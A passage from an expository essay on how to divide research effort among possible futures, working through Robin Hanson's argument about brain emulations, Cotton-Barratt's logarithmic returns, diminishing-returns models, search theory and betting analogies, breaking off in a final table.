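# Diminishing returns and the division of research effort among possible futures

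## Dividing research among futures of which only one will happen

People who study the long-term future often use scenarios, which are mutually exclusive ways the future could go, described in enough detail to study. Only one scenario will happen, and nobody knows in advance which, so most of the work will turn out to concern futures that never happen. Researchers and their funders still have to decide how much work to put into each scenario. The best division depends on how likely the scenarios are and how quickly further work on each one becomes less useful.

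The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, came to this question in 2016 while defending his choice of subject. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which the first machines with broadly human-level abilities are "ems", or software emulations of particular human brains. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the idea to the science journalist John Horgan by comparing it to running an old computer program on a new machine. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, by writing an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one. To emulate a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, sufficiently fine brain scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson thought none of these was good enough yet but expected all of them within roughly a century. Ems could copy themselves and run faster than people.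 On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that they would run at a thousand times human speed and that the economy would double about every month, compared with about every fifteen years now.

### Hanson's argument and what he took back

Critics kept telling Hanson that he had studied the wrong scenario. They expected ordinary AI, which people write as explicit code (Hanson included machine learning in this), to arrive before brain emulations, or ems. In *Idea Talkers Clump*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimated that ordinary AI received at least one hundred times as much attention as ems, and he very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first. He offered a bet in which he would collect $1,000 if ems came first and pay $100 if other AI did. He would break even on average if ems had a 1 in 11 chance of coming first, so he presumably thought their chance was higher.

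He also argued more generally that the first people to study a scenario pick the easy results, so further effort yields less once many have worked on it. Attention to future scenarios should therefore "probably be spread out more evenly than are probabilities". He saw little sign here of the opposite pattern, in which a topic needs a critical mass of workers before it becomes productive, and he had met sharply diminishing returns while writing his own book. Even if ems were only 1% as likely as ordinary AI, he wrote, we would want much more than 1% of thinkers to study them.

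In a note at the end of the same post, Hanson told readers to disregard this general argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, the best division of effort is exactly proportional to probability. Returns diminish in that case, yet effort should not be spread more evenly than the probabilities. Hanson did not withdraw his advice to individual thinkers that working on a neglected topic is an easy way to make disproportionate progress.

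A second note points to a reply by the futurist Anders Sandberg, *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, on aleph.se. Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition, put it into a simple model, and found that with known probabilities an even division did worse on average than one favouring the likely scenarios. (Sandberg's paraphrase has a hundred times more *people* working on ordinary AI. Hanson's estimate was of attention, and he had companies, demos, conferences and media articles in mind, which is a looser quantity.)

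In the original post, Hanson claimed that the next researcher should work on a neglected scenario, given where everyone else already works, and that total effort should be divided among scenarios more evenly than probability is. He later withdrew the claim about total effort but kept the first.

### Three rules for the same problem

Hanson has stated his view on total effort elsewhere, and his statements do not agree. He told Horgan that if the future is important enough for a hundred books exploring scenarios, then every scenario with at least a one percent chance is worth a book, and that ems meet that standard. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, the interviewers summarise him as wanting futurists to explore scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". His withdrawn 2016 rule would divide effort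 more evenly than the probabilities.

One number is enough to compare them. Suppose people divide effort in proportion to probability raised to a power α, the allocation exponent. With α = 0 every scenario gets the same, with α = 1 the division is proportional, above 1 it favours the likely scenarios, and between 0 and 1 it is more even than the probabilities. Take four scenarios with chances of 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5%:

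| Scenario | Probability | Equal shares above a 1% threshold | Proportional (α = 1) | More even (α = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| C | 9.5% | 33% | 9.5% | 18% |
| D | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 4% |

The threshold column applies a strict reading of Hanson's rule. He asked for one book on each scenario that qualifies, which sets a minimum but leaves open how to divide the remaining books. Even on a looser reading, the rule does not require a book on D, while the rule of 2016 would give D about eight times its proportional share. The rules give the same division only when all scenarios are equally likely, which is the case Hanson described in Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, where he spoke of a hundred books on a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each.

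The "kicker" can change a scenario's share of research as much as the exponent does. If D would be ten times as consequential as the others, and we weight it tenfold, its share under the proportional rule rises from 0.5% to 4.8%, close to what it had under α = 1/2. The increase comes from the higher stakes in D, not from a change in the returns to research. According to AI Impacts, Hanson did not think the kicker raised AI's share much, because he doubted that AI would destroy much more future value than other scenarios, and he thought AI risk took up far too large a fraction of the people thinking seriously about the future.

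Any rule of this kind also requires someone to decide where one scenario ends and the next begins. If a scenario with a 1.5% chance is split into three equal variants, none of them passes the one percent threshold, whereas splitting scenario A into sixty variants earns it sixty books. The exponent has a similar but milder effect. Splitting a scenario increases the total effort its parts receive when α is below 1 and reduces it when α is above 1. Only the proportional rule is unaffected by splitting. A sensible convention is to define a scenario as the full range of futures that one body of work can serve. Hanson seems to have had something like this in mind when he said he expected his analysis to apply to a large cloud of similar scenarios.

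In a later post, *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how to make the future better, whereas his earlier rules are about understanding it. He weighed a scenario's desirability, its likelihood, and how easily anyone could influence it. His example was a list of sixteen ways in which "cultural drift" might play out, by which he means the slide of societies into habits that harm them. The scenario he had most hope for as a policy was a form of government steered by betting markets, which had come last for likelihood in his own polls and fourth from last for influence. He preferred it because he could see a concrete proposal that would lead there. Someone trying to improve the future can reasonably ignore a probable scenario that nobody can change.

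### What work on a scenario is worth

If the studied scenario arrives, the research can help people find solutions suited to it. Hanson argued in a 2015 research proposal, *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, that solutions should depend on context. A solution robust enough to work in every context can take a lot of resources, and people who know the context of a problem can address it with fewer. A legislature with a detailed em scenario could draft rules on the ownership of copies before the first copy existed, though those rules would be useless if ordinary AI came first. It would also know which developments to watch for as warnings, and could make better decisions about pensions or schooling in the meantime.

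That last sentence is too strong as a general claim, as suggested by Hanson's own figures, which Sandberg quotes in his review of *The Age of Em* on aleph.se. Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% unconditionally. If both figures are at their minimum and the analysis helps only when the assumptions hold, the assumptions must have a one in three chance of being true. If their chance is nearer to the 1 in 11 at which the bet breaks even, the analysis must also be useful in about 8% of situations where they fail. So Hanson either thought ems were much more likely than the bet required, or expected some of the work to apply to futures without them. The latter is plausible because, as Sandberg points out, the book's central economic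 argument, that an economy grows radically once it can copy its workers like capital, seems to hold for both ems and ordinary AI.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thought 30% was too high. He argued that everything in the book depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory settles this. He believed people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. He ranked the book against tenured social scientists given the same task, placing it around the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. Caplan's premise is also a guess, but his criticism illustrates how work on a scenario can be worth little, even when the scenario occurs, if the analyst got the foundations wrong.

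Hanson chose to study ems, though they were never the most likely scenario, partly because some scenarios are easier to study. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he divides the future into possible scenarios, defines each by concrete assumptions, and uses theory to fill in the rest. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, on Overcoming Bias, he recommended starting from a baseline that is simple to analyse, even if another is more probable. A major war may be likely within a century, but a forecaster may do better to start from a century without one and add particular wars as variations. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost first, because although they are probably not there, it is a good place to plan the search in the dark. Sandberg describes the em scenario as a small gap in the mist. Neuroscience and economics limit what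 ems could be like, but there are few limits on what a mind designed from scratch could be like.

### A model of the problem

The basic model, which is Sandberg's with a general returns function in place of his particular one, ignores most of these complications. There are N scenarios with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. There is a fixed budget of effort, also set to 1, and scenario i receives a share aᵢ of it. If scenario j comes about, the work on j yields a value f(aⱼ) and the work on every other scenario yields nothing. Before anyone knows which scenario will occur, the expected value of a division is

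V = p₁f(a₁) + p₂f(a₂) + … + p_N f(a_N).

The marginal value of work on a scenario is the value that the next unit of effort adds, given the effort already spent. If the scenario occurs, this is the slope of f at aᵢ, so the expected marginal value is pᵢ times that slope. Returns diminish when the slope falls as effort on the scenario rises. Moving some effort from a scenario where pᵢ times the slope is low to one where it is high improves the division. At the best division, no such improvement is possible, and the product is the same for every scenario that receives any effort.

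The model uses the same function f for every scenario, so it ignores that some scenarios may be easier to research than others. It also ignores differences in stakes, which could be included by weighting each term, and the possibility that research on one scenario is useful in another. Sandberg chose f(a) = √a, so four times the effort yields twice the value.

### The next researcher and the whole field

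Hanson's square-root function shows that one of the two claims in his post can be true while the other is false. Suppose scenario A has an 80% chance and scenario B a 20% chance, and the value of the work on each grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. At present, 83 people work on A and one works on B. An 85th person is about to choose which scenario to work on.

The newcomer would add 0.8 × (√84 − √83), or about 0.044, by working on A and 0.2 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.083, by working on B. The gain on B is nearly twice as large, so the newcomer should go there even though A is four times as likely. The claim about the next researcher is therefore true here.

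If someone could assign all 85 people from scratch, the best division would put 80 on A and 5 on B. B would then get just under 6% of the effort despite having a 20% chance of happening, so the best division is *less* even than the probabilities and the claim about total effort is false. The best division has an expected value of 7.60, compared with 7.42 for a proportional division of 68 and 17. Even the lopsided field we started from, with the newcomer sent to A, has an expected value of 7.53. A funder who saw how much good one more person would do on B, and concluded that B deserved 20% of the people, would therefore make things worse. There is a strong case for sending the first few newcomers to B, but not for sending more once five people work there.

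The claims can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose marginal value falls much faster, to a quarter each time the number of workers doubles. B should then have a third of the people, well above its 20% probability. But if 40 out of 100 people already work on B, the next person should join A, even though A is already the larger field.

Hanson saw sharply diminishing returns on his own book, but we can't infer from this which of these cases we are in. Under square-root returns, the hundredth worker adds about a twentieth of what the first one did. Anyone would see that as a sharp decline, yet the best division still puts more effort into the likely scenario.

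## Why early work on a question finds more than later work

The falloff exponent, η (eta), measures how steeply marginal value falls. If x is the effort already spent and marginal value is proportional to x^(−η), then doubling x divides marginal value by 2^η. Constant returns have η = 0, square-root returns have η = 1/2 and logarithmic returns have η = 1. The table gives marginal value as a percentage of its value after one unit of effort.

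| Effort already spent | η = 1/2 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

If work on ordinary AI and work on ems followed the same curve, the last row would show the effect of Hanson's hundredfold difference in attention, leaving aside how likely each future is. An hour on ordinary AI could be worth a tenth or a ten-thousandth as much as an hour on ems.

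Few real curves keep the same exponent throughout. At effort level x, η is the percentage by which marginal value drops when effort rises by one percent. For the value function f from the basic model, η = −x·f″(x)/f′(x).

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Returns can fall even when a field has no easy findings to make first, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt, whose reminder led Hanson to withdraw his rule, had worked this out in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it once they have put in D units of effort and gain nothing before then. For an economical fusion reactor, for example, we don't know D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range for D deserves more than a 30% probability.

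The simplest belief that fits is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. If L is the lowest plausible cost and H the highest, the chance of having solved the problem by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/L) / ln(H/L).

Suppose solving a problem will cost between $100,000 and $1 billion, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four orders of magnitude. This passes the 30% test. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, while adding $1 million to a budget of $100 million adds about 0.11 points. Every doubling adds 7.5 points, so the exponent is 1. The problem is still either solved or not, and only the expected value follows the smooth curve, but the basic model adds up expected values.

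These figures describe a plan made before work begins. Someone who arrives later and finds the problem still unsolved knows that D is larger than what people have spent so far and should rule out lower values. If the first $1 million has failed, the second million has a 10% chance of success. If $100 million has failed, the next million has a 0.43% chance. The newcomer's chance of success therefore falls by a factor of about 23 between the two cases, whereas the planner's falls by a factor of 70. A newcomer who used the planner's figures to compare a neglected problem with a crowded one would overstate the neglected problem's advantage by a factor of three.

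This correction shrinks if the problem may be impossible. In the discussion under his post, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the value of the work by one's best current estimate of the probability that a solution exists. That estimate should fall as attempts fail. An initial estimate of 50% drops to 43% after $1 million of unsuccessful work and to 20% after $100 million. With this adjustment, the newcomer's prospects fall by a factor of about 50.

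Cotton-Barratt also considers a belief with no upper limit on cost, the Pareto distribution, which he derives by assuming complete ignorance of the problem's scale. Once people have spent z without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is a constant divided by z, so the exponent for a newcomer is 1. He doesn't expect either belief to hold where people know more about the problem. For example, if a project includes a predictable chore costing $1,000, spending $10 and then $20 achieves nothing. If a slow method is certain to work at $100,000, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount.

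Cotton-Barratt's later technical report, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), also counts future work as effort. In the formula it uses, x is the total effort that people will have put into a problem by the time anyone needs the answer. A scenario with two researchers today and a thousand expected over the next thirty years is therefore less neglected than it looks.

### Many problems, cheapest first

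A field usually contains many problems, and researchers solve some of them long before others. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that actual total returns in such a field, not just expected returns, grow with the logarithm of effort. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about a week each, ten that take ten weeks, ten that take a hundred and ten that take a thousand, all equally valuable to solve. Researchers who start with the quickest problems spend 10 weeks on the first ten, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000 weeks on the later batches, so they gain ten more solutions each time total effort grows roughly tenfold.

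The law still holds approximately when solutions differ in value, provided that their benefits vary less widely than the effort they require and are mostly unrelated to it, because a batch of problems at each level of difficulty is then worth about the same. It fails if one discovery is worth more than everything else in the field, since most of the value then arrives at once. It also changes if easier problems tend to be more important. If the average benefit halves with each tenfold rise in the effort required, marginal value falls twentyfold whenever total effort rises tenfold, and η is about 1.3. If the average benefit doubles instead, η is about 0.7. Cotton-Barratt thought that the simplest breakthroughs only sometimes bring the biggest benefits, but whether they do can move η above or below 1, and so can decide whether Hanson's withdrawn rule was right.

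Even without such a link, the law holds only in the middle of a field's life. It requires a similar number of problems at every order of magnitude of effort, but the easiest problem sets a lower limit, and eventually no problems are left. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has a hundred equally valuable problems, the first taking 1 unit of effort and each later one taking 5% more. If people solve them from easiest to hardest, doubling the total effort from 1 to 2 units solves about one more problem. Going from 16 to 32 solves seven or eight more, and going from 128 to 256 about thirteen. The gain then settles at fourteen per doubling, as the law predicts. By 2,048 units only five problems remain, so further effort can solve at most five more.

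The exponent in this example is x/(x + 20) until the problems run out. It starts near zero, reaches 1/2 after 20 units, when people have solved about fourteen of the hundred problems, and then approaches 1. So young fields should have lower exponents than mature ones. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects returns early in a field to be higher than the law implies. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of leading contributors, which followed a square root in new fields and a logarithm in mature ones.

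Nobody knows in advance exactly which problems are easy. At the opposite extreme, people work on all of them at once with equal effort and find out which are easy only by solving them. Cotton-Barratt found that in his hundred-problem example, marginal value then falls by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, rather than the factor of 2 expected under the law. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. With two hundred problems, the factor is 1.9 and the exponent about 0.9. The factors fall short of 2 because effort concentrates on fewer and fewer remaining problems, which he suspected was an artefact of fixing the list at the start.

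### A stock that runs out

A fixed list matters more when the findings are about equally hard and the difficulty lies in coming across them. Suppose a scenario holds a finite stock of things worth knowing, and each small unit of effort finds a constant fraction k of what remains. The remainder then shrinks exponentially, to e^(−kx) after effort x, so the value found so far is

f(x) = 1 − e^(−kx).

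Marginal value is the slope, k·e^(−kx). A one percent rise in effort x lowers it by kx percent, so the falloff exponent is kx. This exponent starts at zero and grows in proportion to effort, without limit. It passes 1 when people have found 63% of the stock, and from then on marginal value falls more steeply than it would under logarithmic returns.

Software testing gives a clean example. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, collected eleven studies in which test users or expert evaluators looked for flaws in a user interface. They fitted the formula 1 − (1 − λ)^n to the share of flaws that n people had found, where λ is the chance that one person finds an average flaw. The mean λ was 0.31, equivalent to k = 0.37 per person, which gives these values:

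| People | Share of flaws found | Added by the last person | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31 points | 0.4 |
| 2 | 52% | 21 points | 0.7 |
| 5 | 84% | 7 points | 1.9 |
| 10 | 98% | 1 point | 3.7 |

How quickly the problems ran out depended on the size of the subject. For a large office suite, λ was only 0.12. Fifteen users found 145 problems, 76 of them seen by only one user, and the fitted model estimated a total of 166. When independent searchers mostly report different things, a lot is probably still undiscovered. A funder could check a scenario the same way by asking several analysts to study it separately and counting how many of their conclusions match.

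The formula underestimates how much people differ from one another, and how much flaws do. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* reports that it can fail badly at predicting how many users a realistic web test needs, and attributes the failure to its assumptions about how individuals differ in discovering problems. If some findings are much harder to make than others, early searchers keep making the same obvious ones, and many obscure ones remain undiscovered.

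Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, calculate the returns when the tail is very long. They model an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them and retrains on those it accepts, but the relevant part applies to any random search with repeats. If the chance of finding the nth most obvious discovery falls as n^(−s), with s above 1, the effort needed to make D different discoveries grows as D^s. With s = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as much effort. Discoveries therefore grow as the square root of effort, the function Sandberg chose for his model of scenarios. In general, they grow as effort to the power 1/s, which is always below 1, so returns diminish throughout the search.

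A random search can produce a shallow curve or an extremely steep one, depending on whether the stock of facts to be found has a long tail. But Avestimehr and colleagues count all discoveries equally. If the obscure facts about a scenario are also mostly trivial, the value of the work falls faster than the rate of discovery.

### People who find the same things

Returns fall partly because analysts who don't divide up the work find some of the same things. Suppose each of ten analysts, working alone, would find a random tenth of what there is to know about a scenario. Together they would find 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of it, with the tenth analyst adding under 4 percentage points. They could find all of it if they first divided the topics among themselves. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, derive the same curve from a searcher who draws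 findings at random, like someone collecting cards from packets. With a hundred equally common cards, the first hundred draws yield about 63 different ones and the next hundred only 23 more. They also show that a searcher who starts with the rare cards completes the set sooner. An analyst with unusual training might help in the same way, by contributing what the others would take longest to find about a scenario.

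Outright duplication seems too rare in ordinary science to matter much. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten before they are finished. Hill and Stein found almost the same rate, 2.9%, among protein structures determined between 1999 and 2017. If researchers picked projects at random from a large pool, an overlap of 2.5% would mean that duplication adds only about 0.025 to the falloff exponent. This estimate is probably too low, because researchers avoid projects they know others have started and these counts leave out partial overlap.

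Someone else is more likely to make a discovery in any given year if everyone can see in advance that the question is important. In Hill and Stein's main data, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. In Clancy's illustration, if there is a 2–3% chance per year that someone else makes a given discovery, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%. So a person who leaves a fashionable question about the future can expect someone else to answer it, which is often not the case for an obscure question.

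Duplication is a reason for the next researcher to follow Hanson's advice, because that researcher cannot change what others work on. It is a weaker reason to spread total effort more evenly, because someone who could assign people to scenarios could often also assign them to different topics, which would reduce the duplication.

### Cheap and costly questions about a scenario

The first questions about a new scenario take little effort when existing knowledge already contains the answers. Some are about basic physical limits. If an em runs at a thousand times human speed, a network delay of a tenth of a second feels like a hundred seconds, so ems who want to talk at their natural pace will have to be close together. Working this out takes one multiplication. Other questions can be answered by applying a standard theory to a new assumption. If employers can copy a skilled worker cheaply,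 competition should push that worker's wage down towards the cost of making and running a copy. An economist can reach this conclusion in an afternoon, and it affects almost everything else in the scenario, from housing to politics. Here the easy questions are also among the valuable ones, which raises the exponent.

Caplan's question of which people get emulated stays hard to answer. An analyst could study the incentives of the firms involved, the law on consent and the history of slavery, and still not know the answer. This fits Cotton-Barratt's warning that when a problem is split up, one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty, in which case progress on the other parts helps very little.

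Other questions are hard to answer now because the evidence doesn't exist yet, and effort is a poor substitute for waiting until it does. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson asked whether people should work on AI risk far ahead of time, before they have concrete examples or even know the structure of the systems. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how an em's personality changes after a subjective century can speculate now, but they can't run the experiment until there are ems.

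This may leave a gap in the range of effort that questions require, whereas Cotton-Barratt's law assumes a smooth spread. Suppose a scenario poses ten questions that take a month each and ten that take ten years each. An analyst answers one question a month for ten months, with no diminishing returns, and then one every ten years. The analyst would be right to report sharply diminishing returns, but no single exponent describes them. Hanson's experience with his own book would fit this pattern as well as it fits a smooth curve.

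In his post on aleph.se, Sandberg argued for looking into many scenarios because a "quick dip" into a topic often yields a noticeable fraction of its value. The size of that fraction depends on what makes returns diminish. In the example of a hundred problems solved easiest first, the first tenth of the effort solves 54% of them. Under square-root returns, it yields 32% of the value. If the full effort finds 95% of a finite stock, the first tenth finds 27% of that 95%. Returns from the finite stock fall by far the most steeply at the end, but a quick dip yields the smallest fraction there because returns have hardly begun to fall so early on.

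### When answers open further questions

All of this assumes that research uses up a fixed set of questions, but answers often raise new questions, and new instruments make old ones answerable. Cotton-Barratt remarked that more work in a field generally seems to increase the number of questions people address. Vempaty and colleagues point out that better telescopes allowed astronomers to find new minor planets. These are a good test case because each discovery leaves fewer to find. Samuel Arbesman, in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009), found that the mean diameter of newly discovered minor planets fell by about 2.5% a year between 1802 and 2008, because astronomers had found the big ones first. Telescopes improved enormously over that period, which allowed discoveries to continue but did not stop the decline in size.

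*Big and Small* (2010) draws a more hopeful lesson from the work of Derek de Solla Price, who measured the growth of science. When exponential growth in a field reaches a ceiling, the field may die out, or a new technology may start another period of growth. Refining the existing technology only leads to a plateau.

We can add replenishment to the finite-stock model by supposing each finding opens r new questions, as valuable and as easy to answer as the old ones. The falloff exponent then becomes k(1 − r)x. With r = 1/2, the exponent rises half as fast and the stock eventually yields twice as much. With r = 1, returns never diminish, and with r above 1, they increase. So the objection fully succeeds only if each answer opens at least one new question that is just as good.

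Scenario analysis keeps raising new questions, but their average value probably falls. An analyst who has worked out the effects of ten features of a future separately can go on to study how they interact, and there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Each new question covers a narrower set of circumstances than the question that led to it and relies on more assumptions.

New technology is a more serious difficulty for Hanson's argument, because it raises new questions about some scenarios more than others. Each new AI system gives people who study ordinary AI something new to examine and makes some of their earlier work obsolete, but nobody has built an em. A hundredfold difference in total attention may therefore exaggerate the difference in how thoroughly people have studied the questions that matter now. Suppose only a tenth of the past work on ordinary AI bears on today's questions,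 while all the work on ems is still relevant. The effective difference is then tenfold, and under logarithmic returns an hour on ems is worth ten times an hour on ordinary AI if the scenario studied occurs. Hanson's bet makes ordinary AI ten times as likely to come first, so at those odds the next researcher would have no reason to prefer either.

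## How the best division depends on how steeply returns fall

Comparing an hour on one scenario with an hour on another also settles how to divide a whole budget. In the basic model, the best division makes probability times marginal value the same for every scenario that receives effort:

pᵢ · f′(aᵢ) = λ.

Here f′ is the slope of the returns function and λ is the expected value of one more unit of budget. A scenario should get nothing if even its first unit is worth less than λ.

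Suppose future A has a 90% chance and future B a 10% chance, and value grows with the square root of effort, so that the slope is 1/(2√a), where a is the share of total effort a future receives. If the funder divides effort 90/10, extra effort adds expected value at a rate of 0.47 on A and 0.16 on B. More effort should therefore go to A, although A already has nine times as much. The two rates are equal, at 0.45, when A has 98.8% of the effort.

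When the falloff exponent η is constant, the slope is proportional to a^(−η). Putting this into the condition and solving for effort gives

aᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/η),

so the allocation exponent α is simply 1/η. For the 90/10 case:

| Value of effort x | η | α | Share of A (90%) | Share of B (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| ln x | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| −1/x | 2 | 1/2 | 75% | 25% |

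In the last row value rises towards a ceiling, and 1/x is the distance still to go.

A is nine times as likely as B, so it should receive effort until the marginal value of effort on A if A occurs is a ninth of the marginal value of effort on B if B occurs. A should therefore get 81 times as much effort as B under square-root returns, nine times as much under logarithmic returns, and three times as much under −1/x. The more slowly marginal value falls, the more effort A should get before B becomes equally attractive. Total effort should be divided more evenly than the probabilities only if η is greater than 1.

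With constant returns (η = 0), the funder should put everything on A, the likeliest scenario. With any constant η above zero, it shouldn't, because the first bit of effort on an untouched scenario has unlimited marginal value. Diminishing returns therefore spread effort out, but not necessarily more evenly than the probabilities.

Sandberg found the first row of the table by simulation, as he reported on aleph.se. He drew probabilities at random, tried a range of values for α under square-root returns, and got the best average result at about α = 2, both with two scenarios and with a hundred. His simulations also showed that divisions near the best one do almost as well. In the 90/10 case, the best division has an expected value of 0.906. Ignoring B altogether gives 0.900, which is better than the 0.885 from a proportional division, and an even division gives 0.707.

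### The same rule in betting

Gamblers face the same problem when they divide their money among horses in a race that only one can win. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, prove the rule for a gambler who bets all her wealth and values the winnings according to a power β, which corresponds to 1 − η. If all horses pay the same odds, her best bets are proportional to p^(1/(1−β)). She should bet on a single horse if β is 1 or more, and on all of them if it is lower. At β = 0, the logarithmic case, she should bet in proportion to the probabilities. This is J. L. Kelly's famous result, and it has the same form as the reminder that made Hanson withdraw his claim.

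Kelly's reason for using the logarithm doesn't carry over to research on the future. A gambler who reinvests her winnings over many independent races will almost certainly end up richest in the long run if she maximises the average logarithm of her wealth. But the future happens only once and nobody reinvests the proceeds, so logarithmic returns to scenario research need a separate justification, such as the spread of problem difficulties that Cotton-Barratt described. Risk aversion could also raise the exponent. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) describes the gambler by a risk-aversion parameter, and a funder who especially wants to avoid being badly prepared should likewise divide effort as though returns fell more steeply.

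An easy subject multiplies the hours that people spend on it, much as odds multiply the money bet on a horse. Bleuler and colleagues show that the best bet is also proportional to the odds raised to the power (1 − η)/η. Suppose each hour on B does the work of four hours on A. Under square-root returns, B's share rises from 1.2% to 4.7%. Under logarithmic returns it stays at 10%, and under −1/x it falls from 25% to 14%, because people soon learn most of what is worth knowing about an easy scenario and can spend the time elsewhere. Hanson prefers scenarios that are simple to analyse, but their simplicity is a reason to give them more total effort only if η is below 1 or the results also apply to other scenarios.

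### Why easy findings are not enough

Cotton-Barratt's list of a hundred equally valuable problems, each taking 5% more effort than the last, is a good test of Hanson's argument about low-hanging fruit. Suppose futures A and B each have such a list, and A is nine times as likely as B.

The funder should fund only A until the next problem on A's list would take nine times as long as B's easiest problem. That happens after 45 problems and 160 units of effort. From then on, A should receive nine units for every one that goes to B. B's share of the total rises towards 10% but is still only 9.4% when A's list runs out, after about 2,600 units. The funder is right to leave most of B's easy problems for a long time because there is only a 10% chance that anyone will need the answers.

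The general result depends on separating the number of findings from what they are worth. Suppose effort x produces n = x^s findings, where s is at most 1 and a smaller s means that findings become harder to make more quickly. Suppose also that the value of the next finding, once there are n, is proportional to n^(−θ). The value of the next unit of effort is the value of the next finding times the rate at which effort produces findings:

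n^(−θ) · s·x^(s−1) = s·x^(−sθ + s − 1).

The falloff exponent for effort is therefore

η = 1 − s(1 − θ).

Since s is positive, η exceeds 1 only if θ does. The table gives B's share of the effort when its chance is 10%.

| How findings grow with effort | θ = 0 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (steadily) | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| s = 1/2 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| s = 1/10 (very slowly) | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

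Further down each column, easy findings run out faster and B's share moves towards 10%, from above or below. If each finding is worth as much as the last, B gets less than its proportional share even when easy findings are extremely scarce. If findings lose value quickly, the same scarcity reduces B's share from 25% to 12%. B's share rises above proportional when later findings become less useful fast enough, whereas Hanson's argument was about how hard later findings are to make.

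A θ above 1 is a strong requirement. At θ = 2, the nth finding is worth 1/n² as much as the first, so the first ten findings account for 94% of the value of all possible findings. This could be realistic if all the findings serve one decision. For example, a legislature deciding whether ems should own their copies may need only a handful of facts, after which further detail will not change the law. Such a steep fall is much less plausible if one finding helps with housing, another with pensions and a third with policing, because each is then useful regardless of the others.

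The formula assumes that findings grow as a power of effort, so it does not apply under Cotton-Barratt's law, where they grow only with the logarithm of effort. Under that law, η is already 1 when findings are equally valuable, so Hanson needs to assume only that later findings tend to be worth less than earlier ones, which is quite believable.

The value of preparation is also limited, because nobody can be more than fully prepared for a scenario. If η stayed at or below 1 at every level of effort, enough work would add unlimited value. So η must exceed 1 at some level of effort, and Hanson's withdrawn rule becomes correct for a large enough budget. Whether it applies today depends on how close existing work has come to the limit.

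### When there is only so much to find

The finite-stock model has such a ceiling, and naval planners solved its allocation problem during the Second World War. In *Search Theory*, Richardson (1986) traces the subject to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had to divide a limited search effort between areas of sea where a target might be. Koopman first set out the theory in a confidential report and later published a revised version (Koopman, 1957).

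Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, describes the basic case. The target is in region i with probability pᵢ. A searcher detects targets within a strip of width W and travels a distance L through a region of size S. Because of navigational and other errors, the searcher sometimes covers the same water twice, and the chance of finding the target if it is in that region is 1 − e^(−WL/S). This is the finite-stock curve, with the chance of detection in place of the share of findings made and W/S in place of k. The expected value has the same form in both problems because only one region holds the target, just as only one scenario will happen.

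Setting the marginal values equal gives a simple rule for any two scenarios that receive effort:

k(aᵢ − aⱼ) = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ).

The likelier scenario gets a fixed head start, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities and does not grow with the budget. Let K be k times the total budget. K = 1 would be enough to find 63% of what a single scenario holds, and K = 6 would be enough to find 99.8%. For scenarios with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best divisions are:

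| K | Effort on A / B / C | Expected share found | With a proportional division | With an even division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 39% | 36% | 28% |
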